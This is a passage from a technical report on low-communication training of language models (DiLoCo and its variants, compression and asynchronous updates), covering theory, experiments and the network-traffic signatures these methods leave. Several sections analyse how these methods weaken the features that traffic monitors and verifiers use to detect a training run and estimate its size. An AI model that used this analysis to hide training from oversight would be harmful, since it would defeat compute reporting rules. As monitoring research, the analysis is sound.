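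The updates no longer arrive together if the workers run at different speeds. Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues also tested identical devices, whose updates still arrive together, and found that the model learned less well than in synchronous training. This happened because the server applied the updates one at a time and repeated the momentum step for each. With four identical updates g, the momentum goes from m to β⁴m + (1 + β + β² + β³)g, where β is the decay factor. The influence of earlier rounds therefore fades too fast, and the parameters move too far.

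The paper's improved version changes the momentum step and adjusts the number of inner steps to each worker's speed. A worker running at half speed takes half as many steps, so it finishes a round at the same time as a fast one. The server can also wait for a short grace period after the first update arrives, so that workers finishing soon afterward start again from the same model. Adjusting the steps and adding the grace period both bring exchanges closer together in time. The paper measured learning and not traffic, but based on its algorithms, a well-tuned asynchronous run may scatter its bursts much less than a simple one.

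### Decoupled DiLoCo combines the methods

Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a system that combines infrequent exchange, fragments and asynchronous workers, and can also use 4-bit values. A central component, the syncer, holds the shared model. It waits for a minimum number of workers, usually one, to report, then waits briefly for others. It collects one fragment from each worker that has reported, merges the fragments and sends the result to all active workers, which continue training throughout.

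The model has 24 fragments and the interval is 24 steps, so a worker sends one fragment and receives another at every step. If the fragments consisted of whole layers, workers training a model with few layers would exchange nothing at some steps, which would make the traffic bursty. Douillard, Rush and colleagues therefore distribute individual matrices among the fragments so that most fragments are about the same size. They did this to reduce peak bandwidth, but it also removes much of the contrast between bursts and silence.

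Some regularity remains. An exchange again happens at every step, as in ordinary data parallelism, but with only about a twenty-fourth of the volume. In the models compared, the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, has its own fragment. That fragment is much larger than the others, so one exchange in 24 should stand out. Each worker also sends the syncer a short progress message at every step.

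The syncer's location affects what an outside observer sees. The syncer has one part for each worker, and these parts combine a fragment through an all-reduce. Douillard, Rush and colleagues place the data centers on a ring in their bandwidth calculations, which suggests that each part is in the same data center as its worker and that the all-reduce crosses the links between sites. If so, those links carry a small synchronized exchange at every step, while the asynchronous traffic stays within each site.

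Failures also cause rare, large, one-way transfers. When a worker rejoins after a long interruption, a healthy worker sends it the parameters and the optimizer's running averages, which together are three times the size of the model.

The headline figures for the system describe required link speed, not traffic volume. The announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 198 gigabits per second for data parallelism with 0.84 for the new system across eight data centers. The paper's detailed results show that the 0.84 figure is for 4-bit values, and that the system needs 3.3 gigabits per second with 16-bit values. The required speed therefore falls by a factor of about 236 with 4-bit values and 60 with 16-bit values. Volume falls by factors of only 96 and 24, because part of the gain in speed comes from giving each transfer more time. The smaller factors are the relevant ones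 for an observer who measures volume.

### How much traffic remains

Let V be the volume that one worker sends in an uncompressed all-reduce, and t the length of a step. With a compression ratio of c and an interval of H steps, the worker sends V/c once every H × t seconds:

mean rate per worker = V/(c × H × t)

The formula omits fragments, overlap and asynchrony because they mainly change when the data move. For a sparse exchange by all-gather, the effective ratio 2c/M replaces c. The formula also assumes that the workers compress everything they send. In a ring, workers pass on partial sums, so the software would have to compress these again at every hop to get the full benefit.

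Douillard, Donchev and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters using an interval of 100 and 4-bit values, and report 400 times less traffic than with data parallelism. The formula gives the same reduction, since the compression ratio relative to 16-bit values is 4, and 4 × 100 is 400.

For a larger example, assume a model with 70 billion parameters, 16-bit gradients, eight workers and steps of 10 seconds. The gradient is 140 gigabytes, and the ring formula gives V = 2 × 7/8 × 140 = 245 gigabytes. The DiLoCo rows in the table use an interval of 100 steps, and each row adds one change to the row above:

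| Method | Sent per worker in one exchange | Time between exchanges | Mean rate per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 245 GB | 10 s | 24.5 GB/s |
| DiLoCo | 245 GB | 1,000 s | 0.245 GB/s |
| With 4-bit values | 61 GB | 1,000 s | 0.061 GB/s |
| With ten fragments | about 6 GB | 100 s | 0.061 GB/s |

DiLoCo makes the traffic much lighter on average but also much burstier, which raises its peak-to-mean ratio. If each worker's connection to the others carries 50 gigabytes per second, a full exchange takes 4.9 seconds. In ordinary training this is about half of every step, so the ratio in short windows is about 2. With DiLoCo, the same burst occurs only once every 1,000 seconds, and the ratio rises to about 200.

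When the window is long enough, fragments instead lower the ratio. In 100-second windows, the ratio for DiLoCo is 10, because the busiest window contains a whole burst and most windows contain none. With ten equal fragments, each window contains one fragment's traffic, and the ratio falls to 1. In windows of a few milliseconds, a fragment on a fast link still looks like a sharp burst.

An observer also has to record for longer. The Huawei system recognized jobs from one-minute recordings, which would cover six ordinary steps in this example. Most one-minute recordings of the DiLoCo run would contain no exchange between workers, and an observer would need more than half an hour to be sure of seeing two exchanges.

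### Traffic inside a worker

The figures in the example cover only the links between workers. Inside each worker, the chips still synchronize at every step, and that traffic keeps its full signature. Douillard, Feng and colleagues note that workers can use standard data and model parallelism for their inner steps. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, each worker split the model's parameters among neighboring chips, so those chips had to exchange parameters at every step. Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe each of their workers as a smaller version of a conventional data-parallel job.

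Suppose each of the eight workers in the example has enough chips for eight replicas of the model and keeps them identical. The replicas still perform an ordinary all-reduce every 10 seconds, in which each sends 245 gigabytes. An observer inside the worker would measure 24.5 gigabytes per second from each replica. An observer at the worker's outer edge would measure 0.061 gigabytes per second with 4-bit values. Two observers of the same run could therefore measure rates that differ by a factor of 400, and only the one inside the worker would see a burst at every training step.

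Compression can also be applied only between machines. In the scheme described in *Towards Scalable Distributed Training*, the chips inside each machine first combine their full gradients. The machines then exchange only the largest values, and each machine distributes the result among its chips. A monitor between the machines would record sparse traffic, while the links inside them carry the full volume.

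The effect on monitoring therefore depends on where the traffic is observed. A cloud provider that hosts whole workers should still see ordinary training traffic at its switches, unless a worker is small enough to fit in one machine. But the provider may no longer be able to tell how large the run is. Alibaba's monitoring system groups network cards whose traffic bursts follow the same cycle. If the eight workers no longer keep in step, it might report eight training jobs with eight replicas each instead of one job with 64. This could be a serious error under a rule that requires reports on runs above a certain amount of computation, even though the system correctly classified all of the traffic as training. The occasional exchanges between workers would then be the main evidence in the network that they belong to the same run.

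The traffic an outside verifier sees at the edge of a group of chips depends on whether a whole worker fits inside the group. If it does, the verifier sees only the reduced traffic between workers. If a worker spans several groups, its internal exchanges cross the boundary at every step, and DiLoCo does not reduce them.

### Predicted effects on a classifier

The table below shows the predicted effect of each method on the six classifier features for an observer between workers. The entries are derived from the algorithms and calculations above, not measured. Those for compression and asynchronous updates assume that each is used alone and that the exchange schedule is otherwise unchanged, while those for Streaming DiLoCo include the effect of 4-bit values. An observer inside a worker would see no change in any of the features, as long as compression applies only between workers.

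| Feature | DiLoCo | Streaming DiLoCo | Compression | Asynchronous updates | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened, but less so with an all-gather | Largely unchanged | Weakened |
| Burst size | Unchanged | Weakened | Weakened | Largely unchanged | Weakened |
| Period | Weakened: H steps instead of one | Weakened, but less so for deep models | Unchanged | Weakened: each worker has its own cycle | Unchanged: one exchange per step |
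| Simultaneity | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Removed if speeds differ; weakened if the server groups updates | Unchanged or weakened, depending on where the syncer is |
| Stable partners | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, with the server as the partner | Unchanged, with the syncer as the partner |
| Two-way symmetry | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged if both directions are compressed | Unchanged over a full round | Unchanged except during recovery |

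## What theory says about the cost to learning

How much traffic a developer can save depends on how far the interval H, the compression ratio and the staleness can rise before the model learns noticeably worse. Optimization theory describes this effect on learning with convergence bounds, which are upper limits on how far the loss can be above its minimum after a given number of steps. Most of these bounds apply to convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The loss of a language model is not convex, so the bounds are more useful for explaining the effect than for predicting its size.

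### Why workers drift apart

Consider a model with one parameter, x, and two workers with different data. The first worker's loss is x²/2, with its minimum at 0. The second worker's loss is 2(x − 1)², which has its minimum at 1 and curves four times as steeply. The average of the two losses is lowest at x = 0.80. With a learning rate of 0.1, each inner step multiplies the first worker's x by 0.9 and the second worker's distance from 1 by 0.6. After H steps from a shared x, the workers are at 0.9^H × x and 1 − 0.6^H × (1 − x). Training stops moving when the average of these two values is x again, which happens at

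x = (1 − 0.6^H) / [(1 − 0.9^H) + (1 − 0.6^H)]

| Interval H | Where x settles | Average loss there | Share of the distance to that point covered per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.248 | 82% |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.313 | 100% |

The formula is a weighted average of the two minima, 0 and 1. With H = 1 the weights are 0.1 and 0.4, so the steeper loss correctly counts four times as much. Over a long interval each worker almost reaches its own minimum, both weights approach 1, and the difference in steepness no longer affects the average. Further exchanges do not help, because training has already settled.

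Longer intervals therefore bring training to its resting point in fewer exchanges but move that point away from the optimum. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (Wang, 2026) derives the exact worst case of this trade-off for quadratic losses like those in the example. If the curvatures lie between μ and L, and ζ measures how much the workers' gradients differ at the true optimum, unlimited local training ends at most ζ(L − μ)/(2μL) from the optimum. In the example, the curvatures are 1 and 4 and ζ is 0.8, so the limit is 0.30, which the example reaches exactly.

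This kind of drift occurs only when the workers' losses differ in curvature as well as in their minima. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) reports that it disappears for quadratic losses with equal curvature and is very small in many practical applications. It is mainly a concern in federated learning, where participants such as phones or hospitals train a shared model without sharing their data. A developer who owns all the data can shuffle it before dividing it among the workers, which makes their losses nearly the same.

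Even then, each worker sees different random batches, and this noise can cause drift too. Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2020), in *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?*, give an example with a loss that is x² to the left of 0 and 2x² to the right. Suppose that very many workers start at the minimum, 0, with a learning rate of 0.1, and that noise adds 1 or −1 to each gradient. After one step, half of the workers are at 0.1 and half at −0.1. In the second step, the steeper slope on the right moves the first group back by 0.04 on average, while the second group moves back by only 0.02. The mean across all workers is now −0.01 instead of 0. Adding workers does not remove this bias, but averaging after every step does, because the noise cancels before the workers reach different slopes.

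### How often workers need to average

*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) shows how many steps, H, workers can take between synchronizations before drift outweighs the benefit of having more workers. The theorem assumes that all workers draw from the same data, that the gradient changes smoothly, and that the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. It also assumes a limit, G, on the typical size of a random gradient, and a learning rate, η, that shrinks over time. Under these assumptions, the average squared distance between the workers' parameters and their mean is at most 4η²G²H².

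For M workers that each take T steps, the main parts of the error are then proportional to

noise: 1/(MT)

drift: H²/T²

The drift part stays no larger than the noise part if H is at most about √(T/M). Within that limit, M workers reduce the error as effectively as if they had exchanged updates after every step. The longest allowed interval doubles if the run is four times as long and halves if there are four times as many workers. At that interval, the number of exchanges, T/H, is about √(MT), so longer runs still need more exchanges in total.

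The theorem leaves out constants that depend on the loss, so it cannot be used to determine whether DiLoCo's interval of 500 steps is too long. It also gives no guarantee for non-convex losses. Stich cites a result by Yu and colleagues that covers them, but it limits the interval H to about T^(1/4)/M^(3/4), so doubling the maximum interval requires a run 16 times as long.

Woodworth and colleagues asked whether local steps are worth taking at all. Their baseline is large-batch SGD, in which every worker computes H gradients at the same point and the workers combine them all in a single step. It uses the same computation and the same number of exchanges, R, as local SGD. With the constants for curvature, starting distance and noise set to 1, the worst-case errors on convex losses are, up to constant factors,

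large-batch SGD: 1/R + 1/√(MHR)

local SGD: at most 1/(H^(1/3) × R^(2/3)) + 1/√(MHR)

The noise terms are the same, so the comparison depends on the first terms. If the total number of steps T is fixed, R is T/H, and the first terms become H/T for large-batch SGD and H^(1/3)/T^(2/3) for local SGD. Making the interval eight times as long multiplies the large-batch term by eight but the local SGD term by only two. The guarantee for local SGD is better when H is larger than R, as in DiLoCo's main experiment, which had 500 steps per interval and 128 exchanges.

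Woodworth and colleagues also built a loss on which local SGD does worse than large-batch SGD when H is small compared with R. They confirmed the pattern on a small classification problem, where local SGD did worse with 5 steps per exchange and clearly better with 200. A later lower bound, in *Sharp Bounds for Federated Averaging (Local SGD) and Continuous Perspective* (2021), matches their upper bound for workers with the same data, so longer intervals weaken even the best possible guarantee for convex losses in general. For quadratic losses, however, the guarantee depends only on the total number of steps, so longer intervals do not weaken it.

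But when the workers' data differ substantially, local SGD is strictly worse than large-batch SGD no matter how often the workers communicate, according to *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2020).

### Why error feedback works

Compression can stop learning altogether if workers discard what they do not send. Suppose one worker's gradient is (5, 1), another's is (−5, 1), and each sends only the value largest in magnitude. The average gradient is (0, 1), so the second parameter should move. But the workers send 5 and −5, which cancel, and neither parameter changes. With error feedback, each worker sends the second value in the sixth round, when its accumulated total reaches 6.

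The general theory covers contractive compressors, which always preserve at least some fixed share of an update. A compressor C is contractive if there is a number δ, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that for every update v

‖C(v) − v‖² ≤ (1 − δ)‖v‖²

Here ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared values. Top-k sparsification of an update with d values meets this condition with δ = k/d. The loss is greatest when all the values in the update have the same magnitude.

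Let g be the gradient and e the buffer of unsent changes. In each step, the worker compresses e + ηg, applies the compressed part to the parameters θ, and keeps the rest as the new e. Now consider the shadow parameters θ − e, which are where the model would be if the worker had already applied everything in its buffer. Whatever the compressor leaves out of θ goes into e, so the two effects cancel, and

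new (θ − e) = old (θ − e) − ηg

The shadow parameters therefore follow ordinary SGD, except that the worker computes the gradient g at the real parameters θ. If no gradient is larger than G, the contraction keeps the squared size of the buffer below 4η²G²/δ², so the real parameters stay close to the shadow ones, and the gap closes as the learning rate falls. Stich and Karimireddy developed this approach into a general framework that also covers delayed updates.

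The limit on the buffer has the same form as Stich's limit on drift, 4η²G²H², with 1/δ in place of H. In the worst case, sending 1 percent of the values at each step is therefore about as harmful as exchanging all of them once every 100 steps.

This argument requires the worker to keep everything it has not sent, so it does not apply to SparseLoCo, whose buffer of unsent updates decays. That buffer is more like DiLoCo's outer momentum, in which the contribution of older rounds also decays. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* proves that each worker can keep its own outer momentum without changing DiLoCo's result as long as the workers average their full updates, but this equivalence does not hold when the updates are sparse.

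### The cost of stale updates

A stale gradient can make training overshoot. For the loss x²/2 with a learning rate of 1, ordinary gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. If each gradient is one step old, the new x is the current x minus the previous one. Starting from 1 and 1, the sequence continues 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and then repeats. A learning rate of 0.5 lets x converge to the minimum but slows progress.

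Early bounds therefore depended on the largest delay. If s is the acceptable distance from the lowest loss and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, the number of updates needed was at most proportional to

σ²/s² + τ_max/s

where τ_max is the greatest staleness of any update. When the required accuracy is low or the noise small, one very slow worker can dominate this bound. Mishchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays*, show why that is too pessimistic. In their example, one machine computes a million updates in the time another needs for one. The slow machine's update is a million versions old when it arrives, but all the others are fresh, and one bad update in a million should do little harm.

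Average staleness is often much lower than the maximum. *Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization* (2021) cites measurements from a run with 40 workers, in which the maximum was 1,200 and the average was 40. *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD* (Koloskova et al., 2022) links the average to the number of workers computing at the same time. If the gradients are bounded, its convergence bound does not depend on the maximum staleness.

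Some dependence remains without such an assumption. *Faster Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Delays via Asynchronous Mini-Batching* (2024) proves that, for some convex losses and sequences of delays, plain asynchronous SGD with a fixed learning rate must get worse as the largest delay grows. This result does not rule out methods that adapt the learning rate to the delay. For an observer, these results mean that workers need not, in theory, keep close together in time, because a run can still succeed despite a few very late updates.

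### DiLoCo's outer step

Language-model training violates most of the assumptions behind these results. The loss is not convex, and the workers usually use AdamW instead of SGD. The favorable result for quadratic losses covers only methods whose updates are fixed linear functions of earlier parameters and gradients, which excludes AdamW. Most of the bounds also assume that workers simply average their parameters, whereas DiLoCo adds an outer learning rate and momentum.

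The outer learning rate alone can greatly change how many exchanges training needs. In *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024) consider two workers whose losses each depend on a different parameter. With unlimited inner steps, each worker finds the right value for its own parameter and leaves the other alone. Plain averaging covers half the remaining distance to the optimum per exchange, while doubling the outer step reaches the optimum in one exchange.

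Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, find similar benefits for workers with the same data. In their bound, an outer learning rate above 1 can compensate for an inner rate that is too small, but it adds noise. Momentum also raises the effective outer rate, multiplying it by 1/(1 − β), where β is the decay factor. With β = 0.9, the outer rate of 0.7 that they selected for DiLoCo would have an effective value of 7. They also prove that Nesterov momentum in the outer step reduces the noise-free part of the error from 1/(RH) to 1/(R²H), so fewer exchanges can be enough. The proofs assume convex losses and SGD as the inner method, although the paper's language-model experiments use AdamW.

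Agarwala (2026), in *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, argues that combining inner and outer steps directly improves optimization, which would help explain why DiLoCo can be useful even with one worker. If so, a comparison between DiLoCo and ordinary training measures the harm from fewer exchanges minus the benefit of a better optimizer, and DiLoCo could perform only slightly worse than ordinary training, or even better.

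Long intervals can also make training unstable. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) derive an exact condition for this on random quadratic losses in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*. The average error can shrink while the average squared error grows. For example, if each round multiplies the error by either 0 or 1.8 with equal probability, the average error falls by 10 percent per round, but the average squared error rises by 62 percent.

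Whether more inner steps help or harm training depends on each worker's batch size. Above a threshold batch size, long intervals eventually become stable if the outer settings are suitable. Below it, the number of workers needed to keep training stable can grow exponentially with H. Tests on small image classifiers and on language models with 70 million to one billion parameters largely agreed with these predictions, but the theory covers only SGD as the inner method. *Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization* (2026) reports that periodically resetting the outer momentum can widen the range of stable settings.

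### Is there a minimum amount of traffic?

A lower bound on the amount of data that workers must exchange would help an observer, because no future method could use less. But as *Improving the Bit Complexity of Communication for Distributed Convex Optimization* (2024) points out, theorists commonly measure communication cost by the number of exchanges. Few results concern the number of bits exchanged.

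Alistarh and Korhonen (2020), in *Towards Tight Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed Optimisation*, prove one such result. If M machines each hold a different function of d parameters, finding a point within s of the lowest value of their sum requires a total number of bits at least proportional to

M × d × log(d/(Ms))

For quadratic functions, a compressed form of gradient descent achieves this up to a constant factor.

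The bound is very low compared with real training traffic. For the earlier example of 70 billion parameters and eight workers, suppose the run lasts 100,000 steps, the unknown constant is 1, the logarithm is base 2 and s is 0.01. The minimum is then about 350 gigabytes per worker for the entire run, which is less than two uncompressed exchanges. DiLoCo with an interval of 100 steps would send 245 terabytes, 700 times as much. At 10 seconds per step, the minimum averages 0.35 megabytes per second, which would be hard to notice among a data center's other traffic.

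An older bound by Tsitsiklis and Luo is much higher, at d² bits. But *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that the bound assumes machines must send every bit of a number up to a given precision, and that without that assumption the same argument gives only d bits. For 70 billion parameters, d² bits would be about 3,000 times the traffic of the whole run under ordinary data parallelism, so the higher bound cannot describe how language models train in practice.

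Even the lower figure does not apply if every worker has access to all the data. *GradSkip* (2022) notes that workers with identical datasets can train without communicating at all, and one worker could in principle complete the run alone. These workers would exchange updates only to finish sooner, so a useful minimum would have to state how much traffic M workers need to learn a given number of times faster than one. Stich's condition gives a number of exchanges that is sufficient for this speedup, but not necessarily the minimum. The lower bounds for local SGD limit the interval between exchanges, but only for that algorithm on the hardest convex losses, and they do not limit how far workers can compress each exchange. Theory therefore does not give observers a traffic level below which large-scale training is impossible.

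## What controlled training experiments found

Reducing network traffic during training can have three drawbacks, which papers often treat as one. The model may need more training tokens to reach the same loss. Chips may sit idle while data cross a slow link or a failed machine restarts. And a model that looks good after pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, may turn out worse once the developer has fine-tuned it to answer questions. Few experiments measure more than two of these drawbacks.

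Most experiments report the loss on text the model was not trained on, or the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. At a perplexity of 15, the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

### DiLoCo in 2023

Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, eight workers each took another 64,000 steps and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Synchronous training on the same amount of data used 500 times as many exchanges and reached 15.30, a loss about 0.02 higher.

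That comparison used a synchronous run with a batch eight times the normal size. Another synchronous run kept the normal batch size and took eight times as many steps. It used the same amount of data and reached a perplexity of 14.72, better than DiLoCo, but took eight times as long. So whether DiLoCo needed extra tokens in this experiment depends on which synchronous run it is compared with.

The amount of data was also unusually large. Each worker processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, so the eight workers together processed about 270 billion tokens, or roughly 1,800 per parameter. Later studies commonly use 20 per parameter, a rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation.

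Starting DiLoCo from random parameters instead of a partly trained model raised the final perplexity by only about 0.1. Giving each worker a different kind of text, which is in theory harder than giving them shuffled text, made almost no difference (a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.08 with shuffled text).

Using more than eight workers improved the model very little. Training with 64 workers instead of eight, with the same number of steps per worker, used eight times as much data and computation, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96.

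### Model size and number of workers

The most systematic evidence on how many tokens DiLoCo needs compared with data parallelism comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters on C4, with DiLoCo workers synchronizing every 30 steps (H = 30). For every size up to 2.4 billion, they tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for data parallelism and for DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight workers, and they also tuned DiLoCo's outer learning rate. They extrapolated the settings for the two largest models from the smaller ones. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, the total number of tokens stayed the same when the number of workers grew.

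The table gives the loss under data parallelism and how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below it.

| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.003 | +0.023 | +0.069 | +0.136 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.008 | +0.004 | +0.020 | +0.045 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.009 | +0.004 | +0.012 | +0.033 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.009 | −0.003 | +0.006 | +0.025 |
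| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.005 | −0.004 | +0.006 | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.004 | −0.004 | +0.006 | – |

More workers cost more, and larger models suffer less. With two workers, DiLoCo overtakes data parallelism somewhere between 1.3 and 2.4 billion parameters.

The differences in loss are easier to judge as the extra training tokens needed to make up for them. When Douillard, Donchev and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model synchronously on Dolma, a different text collection, its loss fell from 2.67 with 25 billion tokens to 2.52 with 100 billion. At that rate, making up for 0.01 of loss takes about 10 percent more tokens. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in the table would need about 4 percent more tokens with two workers, 12 percent with four and 36 percent with eight. The conversion is rough because the two studies used different data.

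The single-worker column shows the benefit of the outer step alone, which Agarwala's theory predicts. DiLoCo with one worker is therefore the better baseline for isolating the penalty from splitting the work. Against that baseline, the penalty for four workers falls from 0.072 at 35 million parameters to 0.015 at 2.4 billion and 0.010 at 10 billion.

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. Up to 2.4 billion parameters, the table supports this for every number of workers. In larger models, the penalty for four workers stays at 0.006, because the benefit of the outer step shrinks along with the cost of splitting. Less careful tuning of the two largest models may explain this, but the runs do not show that four workers will eventually match data parallelism.

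The paper's fitted curves are also too inaccurate to settle the matter by extrapolation. Its simple power laws imply that four workers should overtake data parallelism at around 4 billion parameters, which did not happen. At 10 billion parameters, the power law for data parallelism gives a loss of about 2.02, while the real run reached 2.090, an error more than ten times the gap between the methods. The largest model trained with eight workers in the comparison has 2.4 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about runs that combine many sites and a very large model.

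### Larger batches

DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches than data parallelism does. In experiments by Charles and colleagues, doubling or quadrupling the batch size clearly worsened results with data parallelism but had little effect on DiLoCo with one worker. DiLoCo's best batch size grew with the number of workers. According to their fitted scaling laws, for a model with 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo's best batch size with two workers is about two and a half times that of data parallelism, and with four or eight workers it is between three and four times.

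This tolerance helps explain why DiLoCo reduced total communication by a factor of more than 100 at 4 and 10 billion parameters, when exchanging updates every 30 steps (H = 30) accounts for only a factor of 30. With a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch means fewer steps and so fewer exchanges. At 10 billion parameters, the fitted batch size is about 3.3 times the data-parallel one with two workers and 4.6 times with four. Multiplying these ratios by 30 gives reductions by factors of roughly 100 and 140.

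The traffic rate an observer sees may not fall by the same factor. If the developer processes the larger batch on the same chips, each step takes longer, so exchanges happen less often. If the developer adds enough chips to keep the step time constant, exchanges happen as often as before and the run ends sooner.

The best outer learning rate was nearly independent of model size, so developers can find it on small models, but it rose with the number of workers. A likely reason is that the pseudo-gradients of different workers are almost at right angles to one another, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues found in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. If each has length R, the average of M of them has a length of only about R/√M, or roughly a third of R with eight workers. The researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. In a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 workers,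 this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5, and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

### How long the interval can be

The experiments' results differ most on the effect of H. In the 2023 study, raising H from 50 steps to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9 percent, or about 0.03 in loss. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), longer intervals did far more harm to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, another web text collection, using eight workers with one GPU each. The last column comes from the paper's simulation of a slow link, and the numbers of exchanges follow from the batch size of about 524,000 tokens.

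| Interval H | Exchanges in the run | Perplexity | Extra loss | Time chips spend computing at 200 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | about 19,000 | 17.53 | – | 1% |
| 100 | 190 | 18.65 | 0.06 | 53% |
| 500 | 38 | 22.67 | 0.26 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 28.17 | 0.47 | 92% |

This run had only 19 exchanges at an interval of 1,000 steps, and it started from random parameters. The 2023 run had 64 exchanges at the same interval and started from a partly trained model. Each of its workers also processed eight times as many tokens per step, which should have helped, since Sharma and colleagues found that long intervals need a sufficiently large batch per worker. A published interval is therefore a poor guide to what will work in another run, and the total number of exchanges may matter at least as much.

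Tuning may explain part of the gap. Koneputugodage and colleagues used DiLoCo's original outer learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9 for every interval, but Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer intervals need a higher outer learning rate.

The two studies also reach opposite conclusions about model size. In the study that tuned the outer rate, long intervals hurt larger models less. In the study that did not, an interval of 1,000 steps barely hurt a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. However, the smallest model was trained on a different dataset, so size was not the only difference. Neither study tested an interval of 500 steps or more with a tuned outer rate on a model of several billion parameters.

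The table also shows that DiLoCo needs more tokens than synchronous training but leaves chips idle for less time. With 30 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, DiLoCo with H = 100 improved from a perplexity of 18.65 to 15.52. At that rate, it would need about 45 percent more tokens than synchronous training to reach 17.53. On a link of 200 megabits per second, it would still finish much sooner, because its chips compute 53 percent of the time instead of 1 percent.

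On the same link, lengthening the interval between synchronizations from 100 to 500 steps seems counterproductive. The chips process 1.6 times as many tokens per hour, but the run would need about three times as many tokens to reach the same loss, assuming loss fell with more data at the same rate as before. Developers therefore have a reason not to use the longest possible interval, even without monitoring.

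### Streaming DiLoCo's saving

Streaming DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.48 when training a one-billion-parameter model on C4 with two workers and a synchronization interval of 30 steps. Ordinary DiLoCo and data parallelism both reached 2.49. An interval of 100 steps gave slightly worse results on small models, but the difference narrowed as the models grew.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues then used all three of their changes together, with two workers, H = 100 and 4-bit values, to train a one-billion-parameter model on Dolma. The longest pair of runs processed 250 billion tokens:

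| | Data parallelism | Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged | 4,418 TB | 11.05 TB |
| Loss | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Hours with unlimited bandwidth | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Hours at 1 Gbit/s | 1,097 | 8.75 |

Cutting communication by a factor of 400 caused no measurable loss in this experiment, and this held at both 25 and 100 billion tokens. Compared with data parallelism, scores were slightly higher on two of three benchmarks and about two points lower on the third, a set of school science questions called ARC-Easy. At one gigabit per second, chips would compute about 77 percent of the time instead of 0.6 percent.

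However, two workers are the easiest case. In the scaling study, two workers also matched data parallelism at about this size, but eight fell behind. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues say the most needed next step is research on more workers with the same token budget.

Letting workers keep training for up to ten steps during an exchange also had little effect on the loss, raising it by less than 0.2 percent in a model with 500 million parameters. Training also stayed robust when the two workers received the same update up to five steps apart. Developers therefore have some freedom to spread out transfers or let workers run at slightly different speeds without visibly affecting the model.

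For larger models, the evidence on idle chips comes from simulations. Charles and colleagues calculate that training a model the size of Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) with data parallelism requires a link of 126.5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time. DiLoCo requires 2.0 gigabits per second if it synchronizes every 100 steps, and 0.7 if it synchronizes every 300. The simulation covers only speed, so it cannot predict the loss at that size.

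### How far updates can shrink

Before DiLoCo, engineers had tried dropping values at random, sending low-rank approximations, and combining sparsification with quantization. Two results show the limits of compression when workers exchange pseudo-gradients.

The practical limit of 4 bits for simple rounding comes from a test in which Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens with frequent simulated hardware failures. Compared with 16-bit values, 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09 percent, 2 bits by 32 percent and 1 bit by 83 percent.

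With 4-bit compression, the average text score hardly changed, from 55.4 to 55.3, but the average image score fell from 36.6 to 34.4. Most of that drop came from one benchmark, MMMU, where scores also varied widely between other runs in the paper. A single pair of runs cannot show whether compression caused the drop.

In tests on the 500-million-parameter model, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues found no loss in quality when they rounded values from 32 bits to 4, but setting some values to zero made the model significantly worse, particularly when they chose those values at random.

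The test does not measure how well SparseLoCo performs, because it used Streaming DiLoCo, which, unlike SparseLoCo, has no error feedback.

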